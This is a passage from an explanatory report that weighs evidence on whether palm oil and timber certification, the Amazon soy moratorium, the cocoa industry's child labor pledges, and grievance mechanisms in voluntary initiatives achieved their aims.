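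The estimate could also be too low. Refiners often change suppliers, and a link between a refinery and a mill had only a 47% chance of lasting from one year to the next. A grower with no pledge might still have left its forest alone, because clearing it could drive away a future customer. The pledges would then have protected forest in both groups, and comparing the two would not reveal that protection.

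The RSPO's new rules took effect in the same conditions. If growers had almost stopped clearing forest by 2018 anyway, a ban could not prevent much. The ban would be more valuable if palm oil prices rose enough to make clearing attractive again, provided that growers still complied. In Brazil, by contrast, traders agreed to boycott soy from newly cleared land while farmers were still clearing large areas, and this soy moratorium contributed to a fall in deforestation.

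Carlson and colleagues warn that tougher rules and closer monitoring could drive growers, especially smaller ones, out of the RSPO, which would then have less influence on problems such as water pollution and workers' safety. They think paying growers more for oil from plantations that conserve forest might work better, since growers currently have few reasons to conserve it.

### Was certification meant to stop deforestation?

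Defenders of certification can reply that these studies measure the wrong thing, that the labels were meant to improve how companies manage land, and that stopping its conversion to other uses is a job for governments. The FSC's stated mission is indeed about responsible management, and the RSPO did not promise zero deforestation in its standard.

The reply is only partly right about the history. Rana and Sills note that environmental groups originally promoted forest certification as a way to slow tropical deforestation, and that this was one of the aims of the groups that founded the FSC. But timber certification does have a better record on the outcome the reply points to, forest degradation, which means damage to a forest that remains standing. The Thünen review found 42 empirical studies of degradation, and about 70% of the results favored certification.

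Much of that research covers only one or a few sites. *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues, 2024) is a larger and more convincing study of wildlife. The researchers set up camera traps in 14 logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. They paired each of seven certified concessions with an uncertified one nearby, and chose sites with similar elevation and similar distances to roads, rivers, villages and protected areas. Cameras at 474 locations took nearly 1.3 million photographs of 55 mammal species.

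The cameras recorded mammals 1.5 times as often in the certified concessions. The difference came entirely from larger animals, which hunters prefer and whose populations recover slowly. Encounters were 2.7 times as frequent for mammals over 100 kilograms and 2.5 times as frequent for forest elephants, but did not differ for mammals under 10 kilograms. The certified concessions also had fewer signs of hunting. This pattern is consistent with certified companies closing old logging roads, banning the transport of wild meat, giving workers other sources of meat and sending out patrols, as they are supposed to.

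The study has no data from before certification, so some of the certified concessions may have had more wildlife all along. Elephants may also move into certified concessions because they are safer there, which would widen the gap without adding any elephants to the region. One certified company refused access. According to Utrecht University's record of the study, the funders included two branches of the conservation group WWF and a program that promotes certified logging. Still, the differences are large, and for animals over 10 kilograms they appeared in all seven pairs, so selection would have to be very strong to produce them alone.

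Certification might also protect forest indirectly, by making logging profitable enough to compete with farming. Utrecht University's *FSC-certification of tropical forests proves beneficial for gorillas and elephants* includes the argument that planting soy or oil palm on the same land would destroy the forest entirely. This indirect protection depends on whether certified companies earn more, and the evidence is mixed. The Brazilian company that Rana and Sills studied reportedly got a 30% higher price for its certified timber. But only half of the results in the Thünen review showed an economic benefit, and a third showed a loss.

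The reply is much less persuasive for palm oil, because even a well-managed plantation has already replaced most of the forest that stood there, while a well-managed logging concession can still shelter elephants and gorillas. Carlson told Mongabay (*Study RSPO certification prunes deforestation in Indonesia but not by much*, 2017) that the findings were no reason for buyers to abandon the RSPO, but that its standard at the time was not enough for companies that had promised zero deforestation. Certified palm oil in those years probably came from land with little recent clearing, mainly because little forest was left there to clear.

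## Did the Amazon soy moratorium do better than certification?

The Amazon soy moratorium saved far more forest than palm oil certification did. From 2006, the companies that bought nearly all the soy grown in the Brazilian Amazon refused any from newly cleared land. Soy farmers could not opt out of this rule, whereas palm oil growers can choose whether to seek a certificate, and those with the most forest to lose seldom do. The moratorium lasted almost 20 years, until most of the buyers abandoned it at the start of 2026.

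### How the agreement worked

In May 2006, Greenpeace published a report that linked three American traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to millions of hectares of Amazon deforestation. *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon at risk* (Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues, 2026) reports that the campaign nearly set off a wide boycott of Amazon soy by large buyers, especially in Europe. By July, two Brazilian trade associations had announced a two-year ban on buying soy from newly cleared land. *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) reports that the associations handled 90% of the trade in Amazon soy. The parties renewed the ban every year or two until 2016, then extended it indefinitely.

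The original cutoff date was 24 July 2006. The parties later moved it to 22 July 2008 to match Brazil's revised Forest Code. The change allowed soy from land cleared between the two dates. The ban on soy from land cleared after the cutoff never expired, so there was little reason to buy such land for soy.

A working group of traders, campaign groups and government agencies enforced the agreement. Each year it commissioned maps of the Amazon's soy fields and compared them with the government's satellite record of deforestation. It concentrated on municipalities with more than 5,000 hectares of soy, which had 98% of the crop in 2018/19, and on clearings larger than 25 hectares, according to Rausch, in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium*. A public land registry and field visits helped it identify the farms responsible, which it put on a list that traders had to check before buying.

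### Nowhere to sell

A palm oil grower without a certificate can still sell to ordinary mills, but a soy farmer on the traders' list lost access to most of the market at once. The farmer then had to find one of the few remaining buyers close by and willing to pay a decent price. Farmers who expected this had little reason to clear forest for soy.

The moratorium also affected people who had never grown soy. Ranchers and speculators often clear forest partly because they hope to sell the land to soy farmers. Since the traders also refused soy grown on land cleared for pasture after the cutoff, newly cleared land became less valuable.

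This depends on nearly every buyer taking part. If only half of buyers refuse soy from newly cleared land, farmers with old fields can supply them while farmers with new clearings supply the rest, and nobody has to change what they do. In the Cerrado, the savanna that borders the Amazon, individual companies' pledges covered less than half of soy exports at the time of Heilmayr and colleagues' study, so the researchers expected efforts to extend the moratorium there to be less effective.

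### How much forest it saved

The most quoted evidence is that the share of new Amazon soy fields that replaced forest fell from about 30% before the moratorium to about 1% afterward (Mongabay, *Brazil's soy moratorium dramatically reduced Amazon deforestation*, 2015). This shows that farmers largely complied, but it doesn't show that the forest survived, because farmers could have planted soy on old pasture while ranchers cleared forest for new pasture. The government was also cracking down on deforestation in the same years, and the deforestation rate had begun to fall before the moratorium started.

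To separate these causes, Heilmayr and colleagues sampled points of forest on a two-kilometer grid and recorded when each one disappeared between 2002 and 2016. They made two comparisons. The moratorium applied only in the Amazon biome, the natural region of rainforest, but many government policies applied throughout the "Legal Amazon," an administrative region that also includes part of the Cerrado. Forest on the Cerrado side was therefore subject to many of the same policies but not to the moratorium. The government may have policed the rainforest more strictly, however, so the researchers also compared land suitable for soy with land that was not. Stricter policing should have protected both kinds of land, while the moratorium should mainly have protected the first. The estimated effect is

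(A<sub>soy</sub> − C<sub>soy</sub>) − (A<sub>other</sub> − C<sub>other</sub>)

where A and C are the changes in yearly forest loss in the Amazon and the Cerrado after 2006, on land suitable for soy and on other land. The first bracket came to −0.70 percentage points and the second to −0.13, which leaves −0.57. The researchers' full model estimates everything together and controls for other factors, and it gives a reduction of 0.66 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.98.

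By this estimate, the moratorium cut deforestation on soy-suitable land by 35% (±16 percentage points) and saved 18,000 (±9,000) square kilometers of forest in its first decade. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but both ranges exclude zero. Before 2006, forest loss followed similar trends in the areas compared, which supports the method.

The moratorium accounts for only about a quarter of the fall in deforestation on this land since 2002. Much of the rest probably came from government action and lower crop prices. The moratorium's apparent effect remained when the researchers accounted for particular policies, such as limits on farm credit and a blacklist of municipalities with heavy clearing.

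The agreement also depended on public data. Heilmayr and colleagues estimated by how many percentage points yearly forest loss changed under the moratorium, depending on whether the working group monitored the area and whether the property was in the land registry.

| | Not in the registry | In the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Not monitored | −0.16 | −1.15 |
| Monitored | −1.14 | −1.53 |

The −0.16 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the traders' threat alone achieved little where nobody could tell who had cleared which land. Registration also had no detectable effect where the moratorium didn't apply. Some farmers may have registered because they already sold to the traders, so part of the pattern in the table could reflect selection.

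### Did farmers clear other land instead?

Heilmayr and colleagues tested in several ways whether the moratorium had pushed soy into the Cerrado, which would have inflated their estimate. Soy-suitable land in the Cerrado near the Amazon border did not lose forest faster than similar land farther away. Across the Cerrado, deforestation fell at least as much on soy-suitable land as on other land. If soy farmers had moved there, one would expect a smaller drop on soy-suitable land.

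The agreement restricted only where farmers planted soy, so they could also have cleared forest on their own properties for cattle or other crops. Such clearing did not increase significantly on Amazon soy farms compared with farms in the Cerrado. Forest loss for uses other than soy also did not rise significantly in the Amazon as a whole. However, Luciana Gatti of Brazil's space research institute told Dialogue Earth, in *Could end of soy pact lead to Amazon deforestation surge?*, that small-scale clearing had continued and that people cleared land for cattle and later converted it to soy. The rules did not allow soy on land cleared after 2008, but the 25-hectare threshold could have let small cases through.

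None of these tests could detect displacement to distant regions or other countries. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges some evidence that pressure on forests shifted to regions such as the Cerrado. The 18,000 square kilometers are therefore an estimate of forest saved in the Amazon, and the net area saved worldwide may be smaller.

### Exclusion compared with certification

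The moratorium reduced deforestation by almost the same percentage as certification did on palm oil plantations, where the cut was one-third. But even the low end of the soy estimate, 9,000 square kilometers, is more than 400 times the area of forest that palm oil certification saved in Indonesia. The moratorium also covered farmers with a lot of forest left to clear, whether or not they wanted to take part.

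*Have food supply chain policies improved forest conservation and rural livelihoods* (Garrett, Levy and colleagues, 2021) reviewed evidence on certification and market exclusion for soy, palm oil, cattle, coffee and cocoa. It found 37 cases with rigorous measurements of at least one outcome. Forests or tree cover benefited in 43% of the cases that measured such an effect against a counterfactual. In nearly all the certification cases, larger, wealthier or better-educated farmers were most likely to join. Certification often raised farmers' income from the certified crop, but no rigorous study had examined how market exclusion affected farmers' incomes.

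The review covers too little evidence to show that exclusion generally works better. It includes only one rigorous study of whether the moratorium saved forest, because its search ended just before Heilmayr and colleagues published another. It also covers a second exclusion scheme, which had a much weaker result. In 2009 four large Brazilian slaughterhouse companies agreed not to buy cattle from farms with new clearing. Ranches that sold to them directly cleared less forest, partly because they had less forest to begin with. Ranches that entered the land registry early so that they could sell to these companies also cleared less, but those that registered later cleared enough extra forest to cancel the gain. The later ones could sell to other buyers or pass their cattle through ranches that complied, and refusing to buy works much less well when suppliers can get around it this easily.

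### Why the traders left

Opponents of the moratorium succeeded through tax law. In 2024 Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-producing state, passed a law denying tax incentives and public land to companies that refuse crops from legally cleared land. Rondônia passed a similar law. Supreme Court (STF) justice Flávio Dino at first suspended the Mato Grosso law but later allowed its tax rule to take effect on 1 January 2026, as another justice recounts in the STF's *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT* (2025).

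Meanwhile, the national farm lobby had complained to CADE, Brazil's antitrust authority, that the traders were harming competition. *Revive Brazil's soy moratorium* (De Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner, 2026) notes that CADE labeled the agreement "anticompetitive" in 2025. CADE also ordered the traders to suspend it. In November, Dino froze all court and administrative cases about the moratorium (STF, *ADI 7774 TPI / MT*, 2025), so CADE's order was on hold when the traders made their decision.

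They announced their exit on 25 December, a week before the tax rule took effect, according to Mongabay's *Soy giants drop Amazon no-deforestation pledge as subsidies come under threat* (2026). Bunge, Cargill and the Brazilian company Amaggi were among those that left. Repórter Brasil (2026) attributes the exit to fear of losing state incentives worth billions of reais, and Senate hearing testimony gives the same reason (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2026). This explanation is convincing because the antitrust case was frozen and the tax penalty was days away.

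On 12 August 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the moratorium and ended the remaining cases against it, but also upheld the states' right to withhold incentives. According to Macia (2026) in *STF valida moratória da soja*, Dino reasoned that companies may buy from whomever they like, and that states need not subsidize their choices. Three justices thought the court should have left the agreement's validity to CADE. Sá Pessoa (2026) observed in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium* that the main traders' association welcomed the ruling but referred to the moratorium in the past tense. In late November, the press still described the moratorium as abandoned, for instance in Garattoni's (2026) *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia*.

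### The farmers' case

Brazilian law requires landowners in the Amazon to preserve 80% of their land but lets them clear the rest. Farmers object that the moratorium took away the value of this right without a vote in Congress. The working group that policed their land included traders, campaigners and officials, but no farmers. Some also consider the agreement a cartel because it included nearly all the buyers, and say that it held back the region's development. According to Repórter Brasil, a study used by the agribusiness side in court concludes that the moratorium did not reduce deforestation, but experts the outlet consulted dispute the study's methods.

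Rausch and colleagues reply that the agreement restricted farmers little. The Amazon's soy area more than tripled under it, and farmers still had room to expand by nearly 20% on their own eligible land. Soy farms had only about 60,000 hectares of forest that they could legally clear. Most clearing after 2008 broke the Forest Code, so ending the moratorium would make only about 739,000 more hectares of legally cleared, suitable land eligible for soy. WWF's Swiss branch funded the research, and its Brazilian branch supported the moratorium in court, but the figures can be checked.

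The researchers also found that soy farmers in areas under the moratorium received about the same average prices as farmers in nearby areas outside it. This is good evidence against price-fixing, but it doesn't show that nobody lost money. So few farmers broke the rules that their losses would hardly affect the average. Landowners who had hoped to sell forest or new pasture to soy farmers may have lost more, and soy prices would not reflect those losses.

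### How long a successful agreement can last

The traders joined the moratorium because they feared a boycott, and they left when staying threatened to cost them more than leaving would. Dialogue Earth reports that only 3.4% of Amazon soy production broke the rules, so the moratorium did not collapse because farmers evaded it or traders cheated. A pledge like this can last for decades while costs stay low, but a good environmental record does not stop members from leaving when costs rise.

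The moratorium's broad membership helped make it effective but also made it easier to attack. When 90% of buyers refuse the same suppliers, farmers have a strong common grievance and competition authorities have a reason to investigate. Several British and European supermarkets intend to keep avoiding soy from cleared land, and most of the departing traders still have their own deforestation pledges. Rausch and colleagues warn that separate pledges could split the market, with soy from new clearings going to less demanding buyers. They would prefer a single public list of farms without recent clearing, which a government decree already permits. But the Mato Grosso soy growers' association has promised to fight any agreement that recreates the moratorium's restrictions.

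It is too early to measure the exit's effect on the forest. Rausch and colleagues project 1.4 million hectares (±0.67 million) of additional deforestation over the next decade. The central figure is more than three-quarters of the area the moratorium saved in its first ten years. The projection assumes that the exit will reverse the effect Heilmayr and colleagues estimated, so it is not independent evidence of that effect. Deforestation in the Amazon had fallen to its lowest level in a decade by August 2026. In the Associated Press article *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur deforestation*, an Environment Ministry official said it could keep falling, though more slowly, if the government kept up enforcement.

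## Why did the cocoa industry miss its child labor targets?

In 2001 the cocoa industry promised to rid its supply of the worst forms of child labor. It missed deadlines in 2005, 2008, 2010 and 2020, and by 2018–19 children in West Africa's cocoa areas were more likely to do such work than ten years earlier. The early deadlines were for a certification system that companies could have built. The 2020 deadline required a far larger fall in child labor than their best programs seem able to produce. Progress was also hard to check, because chocolate companies have nothing comparable to the satellite maps that soy traders could use to see whether a field had replaced forest.

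### A labeling bill becomes a pledge

In 2001, news reports described child slavery on West African cocoa farms, and Eliot Engel, a congressman from New York, proposed an amendment on labeling. *Chocolate Companies Must Do More to Reduce Widespread Child Labor* (Child Labor Coalition, 2020) says Engel tried to make a child-labor-free label compulsory and the industry fought it. *The Cocoa Protocol (Harkin-Engel Protocol)*, a page by the campaign group Slave Free Chocolate, says the amendment would only have funded the development of a "no child slavery" label. The second account is more likely, because the Congressional Record (2001) lists the amendment under a spending bill for agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration. Still, 291 House members voted for it, so the industry had reason to expect a stricter law later.

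Senator Tom Harkin of Iowa then joined Engel in negotiating an agreement with the industry that replaced the legislation. Two trade bodies, the Chocolate Manufacturers Association and the World Cocoa Foundation, signed the Harkin-Engel Protocol on 19 September 2001, and eight of the largest companies also signed it. The International Cocoa Initiative, an independent organization partly funded by chocolate companies, says in *Harkin Engel Protocol* that this was the first time an entire industry had taken responsibility for the worst forms of child labor in its supply chain.

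The Protocol had six points and a timetable. Its central promise was a voluntary, industry-wide standard of public certification. Harkin told the Senate that the standard would let the industry certify cocoa worldwide as "free of any of the worst forms of child labor" (Congressional Record (2002)). An ILO convention defines these forms, which include slavery, trafficking and work likely to harm a child's health or safety.

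The Protocol set no penalty if the industry failed to deliver the certification it had promised. Governments and nonprofits took part in the work that followed, and the Child Labor Coalition calls the Protocol a multistakeholder initiative, but only the industry made that promise.

### How the targets changed

The certification system was due in July 2005. On July 1, Harkin, Engel and the industry announced that work on the Protocol would continue (*Joint Statement from U.S. Senator Tom Harkin, Representative Eliot Engel*, 2005). Another joint statement followed in 2008, and a new agreement in 2010.

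| Agreed | Due | Target | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | July 2005 | Public certification that cocoa is free of the worst forms of child labor | Worldwide |
| 2005 | July 2008 | A certification system covering half of the cocoa-growing areas | Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana |
| 2008 | End of 2010 | A certification system covering all of the cocoa-growing areas | Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana |
| 2010 | 2020 | A 70% cut in the worst forms of child labor | Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana combined |

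Between 2001 and 2008, the meaning of "certification" also weakened. Senators had expected a guarantee about the cocoa itself, but certification came to mean measuring child labor across a region, reporting on it publicly and describing what was being done about it. A region could therefore complete the process while many of its children still did dangerous work.

The 2010 agreement dropped certification as the main goal. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Declaration of Joint Action to Support Implementation of the Harkin-Engel Protocol* names the parties as the department, Harkin, Engel, the governments of Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana, and the industry. They were to achieve the new objective "through joint efforts by key stakeholders," as quoted in the International Cocoa Initiative's *Technical summary of 2018/9 NORC Survey*. In some ways this was a better target, since it concerned children's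 lives rather than a reporting system. But it covered two countries instead of the world and accepted that 30% of the problem would remain. It also made several parties jointly responsible, so each could blame the others if it failed.

The objective did not specify whether the 70% reduction applied to the number of children or their share of the population. If it applied to the share, with a 2008–09 survey as the baseline, the share of children in the area's farming households doing hazardous work in cocoa had to fall from 30% to 9%, but it rose to 43%.

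Accounts often merge the original 2001 pledge with the later 70% target. For example, *Big Chocolate's child-labor problem is still far from fixed* (Walt, Fortune, 2020) dates the 70% target to 2001, which makes the original pledge look much weaker than it was.

### Who counts as a child laborer

The figures for 2018–19 come from a survey that NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, carried out for the U.S. Department of Labor at a cost of nearly $3.5 million. The team questioned 2,809 heads of household and 5,543 children during the cocoa harvest, and also surveyed 158 communities, 260 schools and 372 sheds where farmers sell their beans (Kysia, Sadhu and Onyango 2020, *Assessing Progress in Reducing Child Labor in Cocoa Production*).

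NORC counted children aged 5 to 17 as child laborers in cocoa if they worked more hours than the limit for their age or did hazardous work. In Côte d'Ivoire, the limit for children under 12 is one hour a week. Hazardous work meant exposure in the past year to sharp tools, heavy loads, farm chemicals, land clearing, long hours or night work. The category therefore includes both a 16-year-old who used a machete for one day and a 9-year-old who regularly works around pesticides.

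By this definition, about 1.56 million children were in child labor in cocoa, 790,000 of them in Côte d'Ivoire and 770,000 in Ghana. About 1.48 million did hazardous work. Among children in hazardous cocoa work, 35% reported cuts or other wounds from farm work, compared with 8% of those who did only safer tasks.

The outcry in 2001 was about child slavery, but some 94% of children working in cocoa worked for their parents or other relatives. The Child Labor Coalition wants the remaining 6%, or roughly 90,000 children, investigated for signs of forced labor. The International Cocoa Initiative thinks they were probably helping on other farms in the same community, because 99% of all the children interviewed lived with a parent or relative. NORC did not try to measure forced labor, and a household survey would be a poor way to find it, since trafficked children may live in camps or on illegal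 farms in the forest. These figures therefore don't show whether child slavery in cocoa has become more or less common since 2001.

### Did child labor really rise?

The table shows the share of children in child labor in cocoa, among all farming households in the cocoa-growing areas.

| | 2008–09 | 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries | 31% | 45% |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 23% | 38% |
| Ghana | 44% | 55% |
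| Areas of high cocoa production | 43% | 47% |
| Areas of medium production | 33% | 50% |
| Areas of low production | 6% | 33% |

Almost all of the rise in child labor came from areas that had previously grown less cocoa. The small increase in the high-production areas is not statistically significant. Over the decade, cocoa output in the two countries grew by 62%, and the share of farming households growing cocoa rose from 55% to 86%.

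On a rough calculation, the spread of cocoa farming could explain the entire increase. If only children in cocoa-growing households worked in cocoa, and these households had as many children as others, the share of their children working in cocoa would have been 56% (31 ÷ 55) in 2008–09 and 52% (45 ÷ 86) in 2018–19. The typical cocoa family would then have relied on its children about as much as before. Some children who now work in cocoa probably used to work in other crops. In 2018–19, 60% of children in these areas were in child labor in farming of some kind.

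Nobody can check the calculation directly, because Tulane University's 2008–09 survey did not record which households grew cocoa. Tulane's 2013–14 survey produced sound data on cocoa-growing households, but sampling errors made its data on farming households in general unreliable. Researchers can therefore compare all farming households over ten years, but cocoa-growing households over only five.

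The five-year comparison is more favorable to the industry. Among cocoa-growing households, neither country had a statistically significant increase in child labor or hazardous work between 2013–14 and 2018–19. NORC's *Increase In Hazardous Child Labor In Cocoa Production* (2020) suggests that programs to protect children may have begun to work. But output grew by only 14% over that period, so families were also under less pressure to find extra labor. A stable rate was still far short of the 70% cut, and in 2018–19 half of the children in cocoa-growing households were in child labor.

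The drop from Tulane's earlier estimate of more than 2 million to 1.56 million does not show that fewer children were working. A group of independent experts found in 2020 that the earlier surveys had weighted their samples wrongly and so overestimated how many children lived in the cocoa areas. Comparing the numbers of children instead of their share is therefore a mistake. The Child Labor Coalition complained that NORC had consulted civil society less than governments and companies about its methods.

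Some other measures improved and others worsened. Children who worked in cocoa reported working 8.3 hours a week in 2018–19, down from 10.6, though the surveys took place at different points in the season. School attendance rose from 58% to 80% in Côte d'Ivoire and from 89% to 96% in Ghana. In Côte d'Ivoire, the share of children aged 6 to 14 who worked in cocoa and did not attend school fell from 33% to 11%. Exposure to farm chemicals worsened the most, rising from 5% to 24% of children, usually because they carried water for spraying or were on the farm during or after spraying. Among children working in cocoa, the share who faced at least four kinds of hazard rose from 7% to 22%.

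### Programs that seemed to work

The World Cocoa Foundation, the industry's trade body, paid NORC for a separate study of the companies' own programs. *Assessment of Effectiveness of Cocoa Industry Interventions in Reducing Child Labor* (Sadhu, Kysia and colleagues, 2020) examined 76 communities where companies had run at least four kinds of program for at least three years. The programs included help for schools, support for women's incomes, local child protection committees, and systems for finding and helping children who did dangerous work. The researchers matched these communities with similar ones in the government-funded survey where the companies' package had not been provided.

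Hazardous work was 15 percentage points (31%) less common in communities with programs than in matched communities, where the rate was 47%. Families with programs nearby were also 17 points less likely to have any child in hazardous work.

This is the best evidence in the companies' favor, but they had an interest in the result, and their partners identified which communities had mature programs. No one surveyed the same communities before the programs began. Companies had deliberately chosen places with a higher risk of child labor, which would tend to make the programs look less effective than they were. But communities where a program lasts three years may be unusually cooperative, which would have the opposite effect.

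Families may also have learned to hide their children's work from interviewers. One Ghanaian caregiver interviewed by NORC had heard in an awareness campaign that the police could arrest someone who let a young child carry a heavy load. She said the warning had changed what she did, but another parent might only stop telling strangers about the work. NORC found that such campaigns had improved knowledge of child labor but had changed attitudes and practices only a little. If some parents hid their children's work, part of the 31% reflects changed answers rather than changed behavior.

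The government-funded study reached a similar conclusion about combined programs from a much smaller sample. The rate of hazardous work was 17 points lower in nine Ivorian communities that had several programs than in nine that had none. Single programs did less. Household income support in Côte d'Ivoire was associated with a 10-point reduction in child labor but no significant change in hazardous work. Safety training in Ghana made older teenagers more likely to wear protective gear but did not reduce hazardous work. Handing out school materials had no detectable effect, though the sample may have been too small to show one.

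Companies increasingly rely on child labor monitoring and remediation systems to identify children doing harmful work on their suppliers' farms, offer the families help, and keep track of the children. The World Cocoa Foundation cites research by the International Cocoa Initiative that such systems can reduce child labor by half "among identified child laborers." That figure leaves out children the systems don't identify. If a system found only half of the working children and half of those stopped, child labor would fall by a quarter, and only on the farms that the system covered.

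### Too few villages, and too high a target

Most children lived in places that these programs barely reached. According to Kysia and colleagues, fewer than half of the communities had received any program, and fewer than a quarter had received four or more. Companies and aid groups had concentrated on high-production areas, but child labor was growing fastest elsewhere. Local leaders and officials also reported that different organizations ran similar activities in the same community, even though other communities had none.

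If a quarter of communities had the full package, and it cut hazardous work by 31% in each, the overall reduction would be about 8%. If it reached every community and worked equally well, the reduction would be 31%, less than half of the promised 70%. More money and better coordination could have helped many more children, but the companies had no tested method that could have met the 2020 target. In its report, NORC also questioned whether the target had been appropriate.

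The industry controlled whether it built a certification system, even though chocolate companies only partly control whether a family in a remote village sends its son to the fields with a machete. Their limited control over families therefore does not excuse the missed earlier deadlines. It also does not explain why the programs still reached so few places 19 years after the pledge.

### Poverty, prices and traders on motorbikes

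Most cocoa comes from family farms of a few acres. By some estimates that Walt cites, many farmers earn about $1 a day, so they cannot easily hire adults to replace their children. In NORC's interviews, some parents in village savings groups said they could now afford day laborers and took their children to the farm less often. Children said the income from cocoa helped pay for school.

Higher cocoa prices would not necessarily reduce child labor. They help families hire workers, but they also encourage farmers to produce more and other families to start growing cocoa. *Publication of the NORC Report*, from the Swiss cocoa industry's joint platform, Kakaoplattform, suggests that rising prices and production may explain why so many more households took up the crop. It also cites an International Cocoa Initiative review that found that changes in income do not affect child labor in a consistent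 direction. World cocoa prices reached record highs in 2024, but the governments of both countries set what farmers receive, and farmers got only part of the increase. NORC did not measure farmers' incomes, so its survey cannot show how much poverty contributed.

Companies also have trouble finding the farms, and they cannot monitor children on farms they have not identified. Many farmers sell to a cooperative or a traveling trader, and the beans change hands several times before a large company buys them. Charity Ryerson of the Corporate Accountability Lab, a legal group, told Walt that farmers had not known they were producing for Cargill and had never seen its program. The companies are partly responsible for this problem, because they could have paid to trace their beans and bought more of them directly from farmers.

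Weak government helps to explain why child labor rose in areas that used to produce little cocoa. Kysia, who led the survey, said that cocoa had spread to places where few people knew the laws on child labor and little was in place to monitor it. But weak government on this frontier does not explain why 47% of children in the established cocoa areas, where programs were most common, were still in child labor.

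### Would penalties have helped?

Terry Collingsworth, a lawyer who has sued chocolate companies, told Walt that the Protocol had "no mechanism that has consequences." The history of the deadlines supports this. Each time the industry missed one, it got a new deadline and usually an easier target, and Congress did not revive the labeling legislation that had led the industry to negotiate. Engel told officials in 2020 that the industry wanted to do the minimum it could get away with.

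However, if chocolate companies had copied the soy traders and refused cocoa from any farm where children did hazardous work, they could have harmed the people this penalty was meant to protect. They would have shut out a large share of cocoa families, including many of the poorest. Those families might have sold their beans through a neighbor or put their children to work on another crop. It would have been easier to justify penalizing companies that failed to trace their cocoa or monitor the farms they bought from, because companies control both.

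The companies say their programs work and mainly need to be expanded. In 2020 the World Cocoa Foundation set a goal of reaching all cocoa farmers with child labor programs by 2025, and announced about $1.2 billion in payments above the market price. That is a large sum for the farmers, but only about 1% of the industry's yearly sales of more than $100 billion. Nick Weatherill, then head of the International Cocoa Initiative, said companies could do a lot but were not solely responsible, given farmers' poverty and lack of alternatives.

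Those arguments are reasonable, but the industry's side has been too optimistic before. About seven years after the Protocol, the International Cocoa Initiative announced a "clear reduction" in hazardous child labor in the more than 250 communities where it worked, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Clear reduction in hazardous child labour on cocoa farms*. The Initiative said most children there no longer sprayed farms or carried heavy loads. Even if those communities improved, children's exposure to both hazards rose across the wider cocoa region in the following decade.

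### Lawsuits and European rules

On the Protocol's tenth anniversary, three campaign groups noted in a statement carried by FoodBev that companies had accepted the voluntary agreement instead of a labeling law. Since then, critics have increasingly gone to court and pushed for mandatory rules.

Collingsworth's group sued Nestlé and Cargill on behalf of people who said that traffickers had taken them to Ivorian cocoa farms as children. In June 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the companies in *Nestlé USA v. Doe*. It held that general business decisions made in the United States were not enough to bring the case under the Alien Tort Statute, the 1789 law the plaintiffs had used. The court did not decide whether the companies had knowingly profited from forced labor.

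The European Union adopted two laws that apply to cocoa. Its 2023 deforestation regulation requires companies to know the plot of land where their cocoa grew, which would also make it much easier to find the farms where children work. Its 2024 due diligence directive covers child labor in large companies' supply chains. Lawmakers have since delayed both. The laws require steps that a company can take itself, such as locating its suppliers and checking on them, and don't set a target for how many children may still be working by a given year.

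## Do people harmed by companies get a remedy?

People who say a company harmed them often struggle to get a court to hear their case, as the plaintiffs in the cocoa lawsuit did. Many voluntary initiatives offer another route, called a grievance mechanism, which lets people complain about harm to the initiative or a company. Garment workers who use one get some benefit fairly often, but villagers in a land dispute with a palm oil company seldom do, partly because the company can leave the initiative.

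### From complaint to remedy

RVO's *Handbook Effective Grievance Mechanisms* (2023), a Dutch government guide, defines a grievance as a problem that a person or group raises about their treatment. Grievances range from everyday annoyances to violations of international labor standards. A remedy puts the harm right, for example through compensation, reinstatement, the return of land, repair or an apology.

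*Unequal access to justice* (Afrizal, Hospes and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail the RSPO's complaints procedure, which follows the usual steps. A complainant writes to the secretariat, says which rule the company has broken and attaches evidence. If the complaint falls within the RSPO's rules, the company has 14 days to respond. A complaints panel, with members from groups such as growers, campaigners and banks, then makes an interim decision, which either side may appeal. The two sides can also negotiate directly or agree on a mediator. The panel can order the company to act, and the RSPO can suspend or expel a company that refuses.

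The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council adopted in 2011, set seven criteria for an effective grievance mechanism. It should be legitimate (people trust it to be fair), accessible (they know about it and can use it), predictable (the steps and time limits are clear), equitable (complainants can get the information and advice they need) and transparent about how cases proceed. It should also be rights-compatible (its remedies respect international human rights) and a source of continuous learning.

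Six of the seven criteria mainly concern procedure, so Harrison and Wielga (2023), in *Grievance Mechanisms in Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*, used a test based on results. They count a remedy as effective if the violation stops and the victims either get their rights back or receive adequate reparation.

### What the written procedures offer

Of the 40 initiatives that MSI Integrity reviewed in 2020, almost a third had no grievance mechanism. Most of those told their members to run their own mechanisms, without setting standards to ensure these worked. Oxfam (2026) reports that many company mechanisms still fail to deliver remedies.

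Of the 27 initiatives that had a mechanism, only ten explained online how to complain in any language besides English. Six offered complainants some form of help, such as an advocate. Seven disclosed the outcomes of specific complaints, and four published how many complaints they had received or resolved. Only three required input from the people harmed when deciding on the remedy.

MSI Integrity based these figures mainly on written procedures, which can differ from practice. Staff may help complainants even when no rule requires it, or may not follow the rules that exist. For example, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Non-State-Based Grievance Mechanisms in Providing Access to Remedy* (Wielga and Harrison, 2021) found that the RSPO did well on the UN criteria but poorly on what complainants received.

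### What happened to actual complaints

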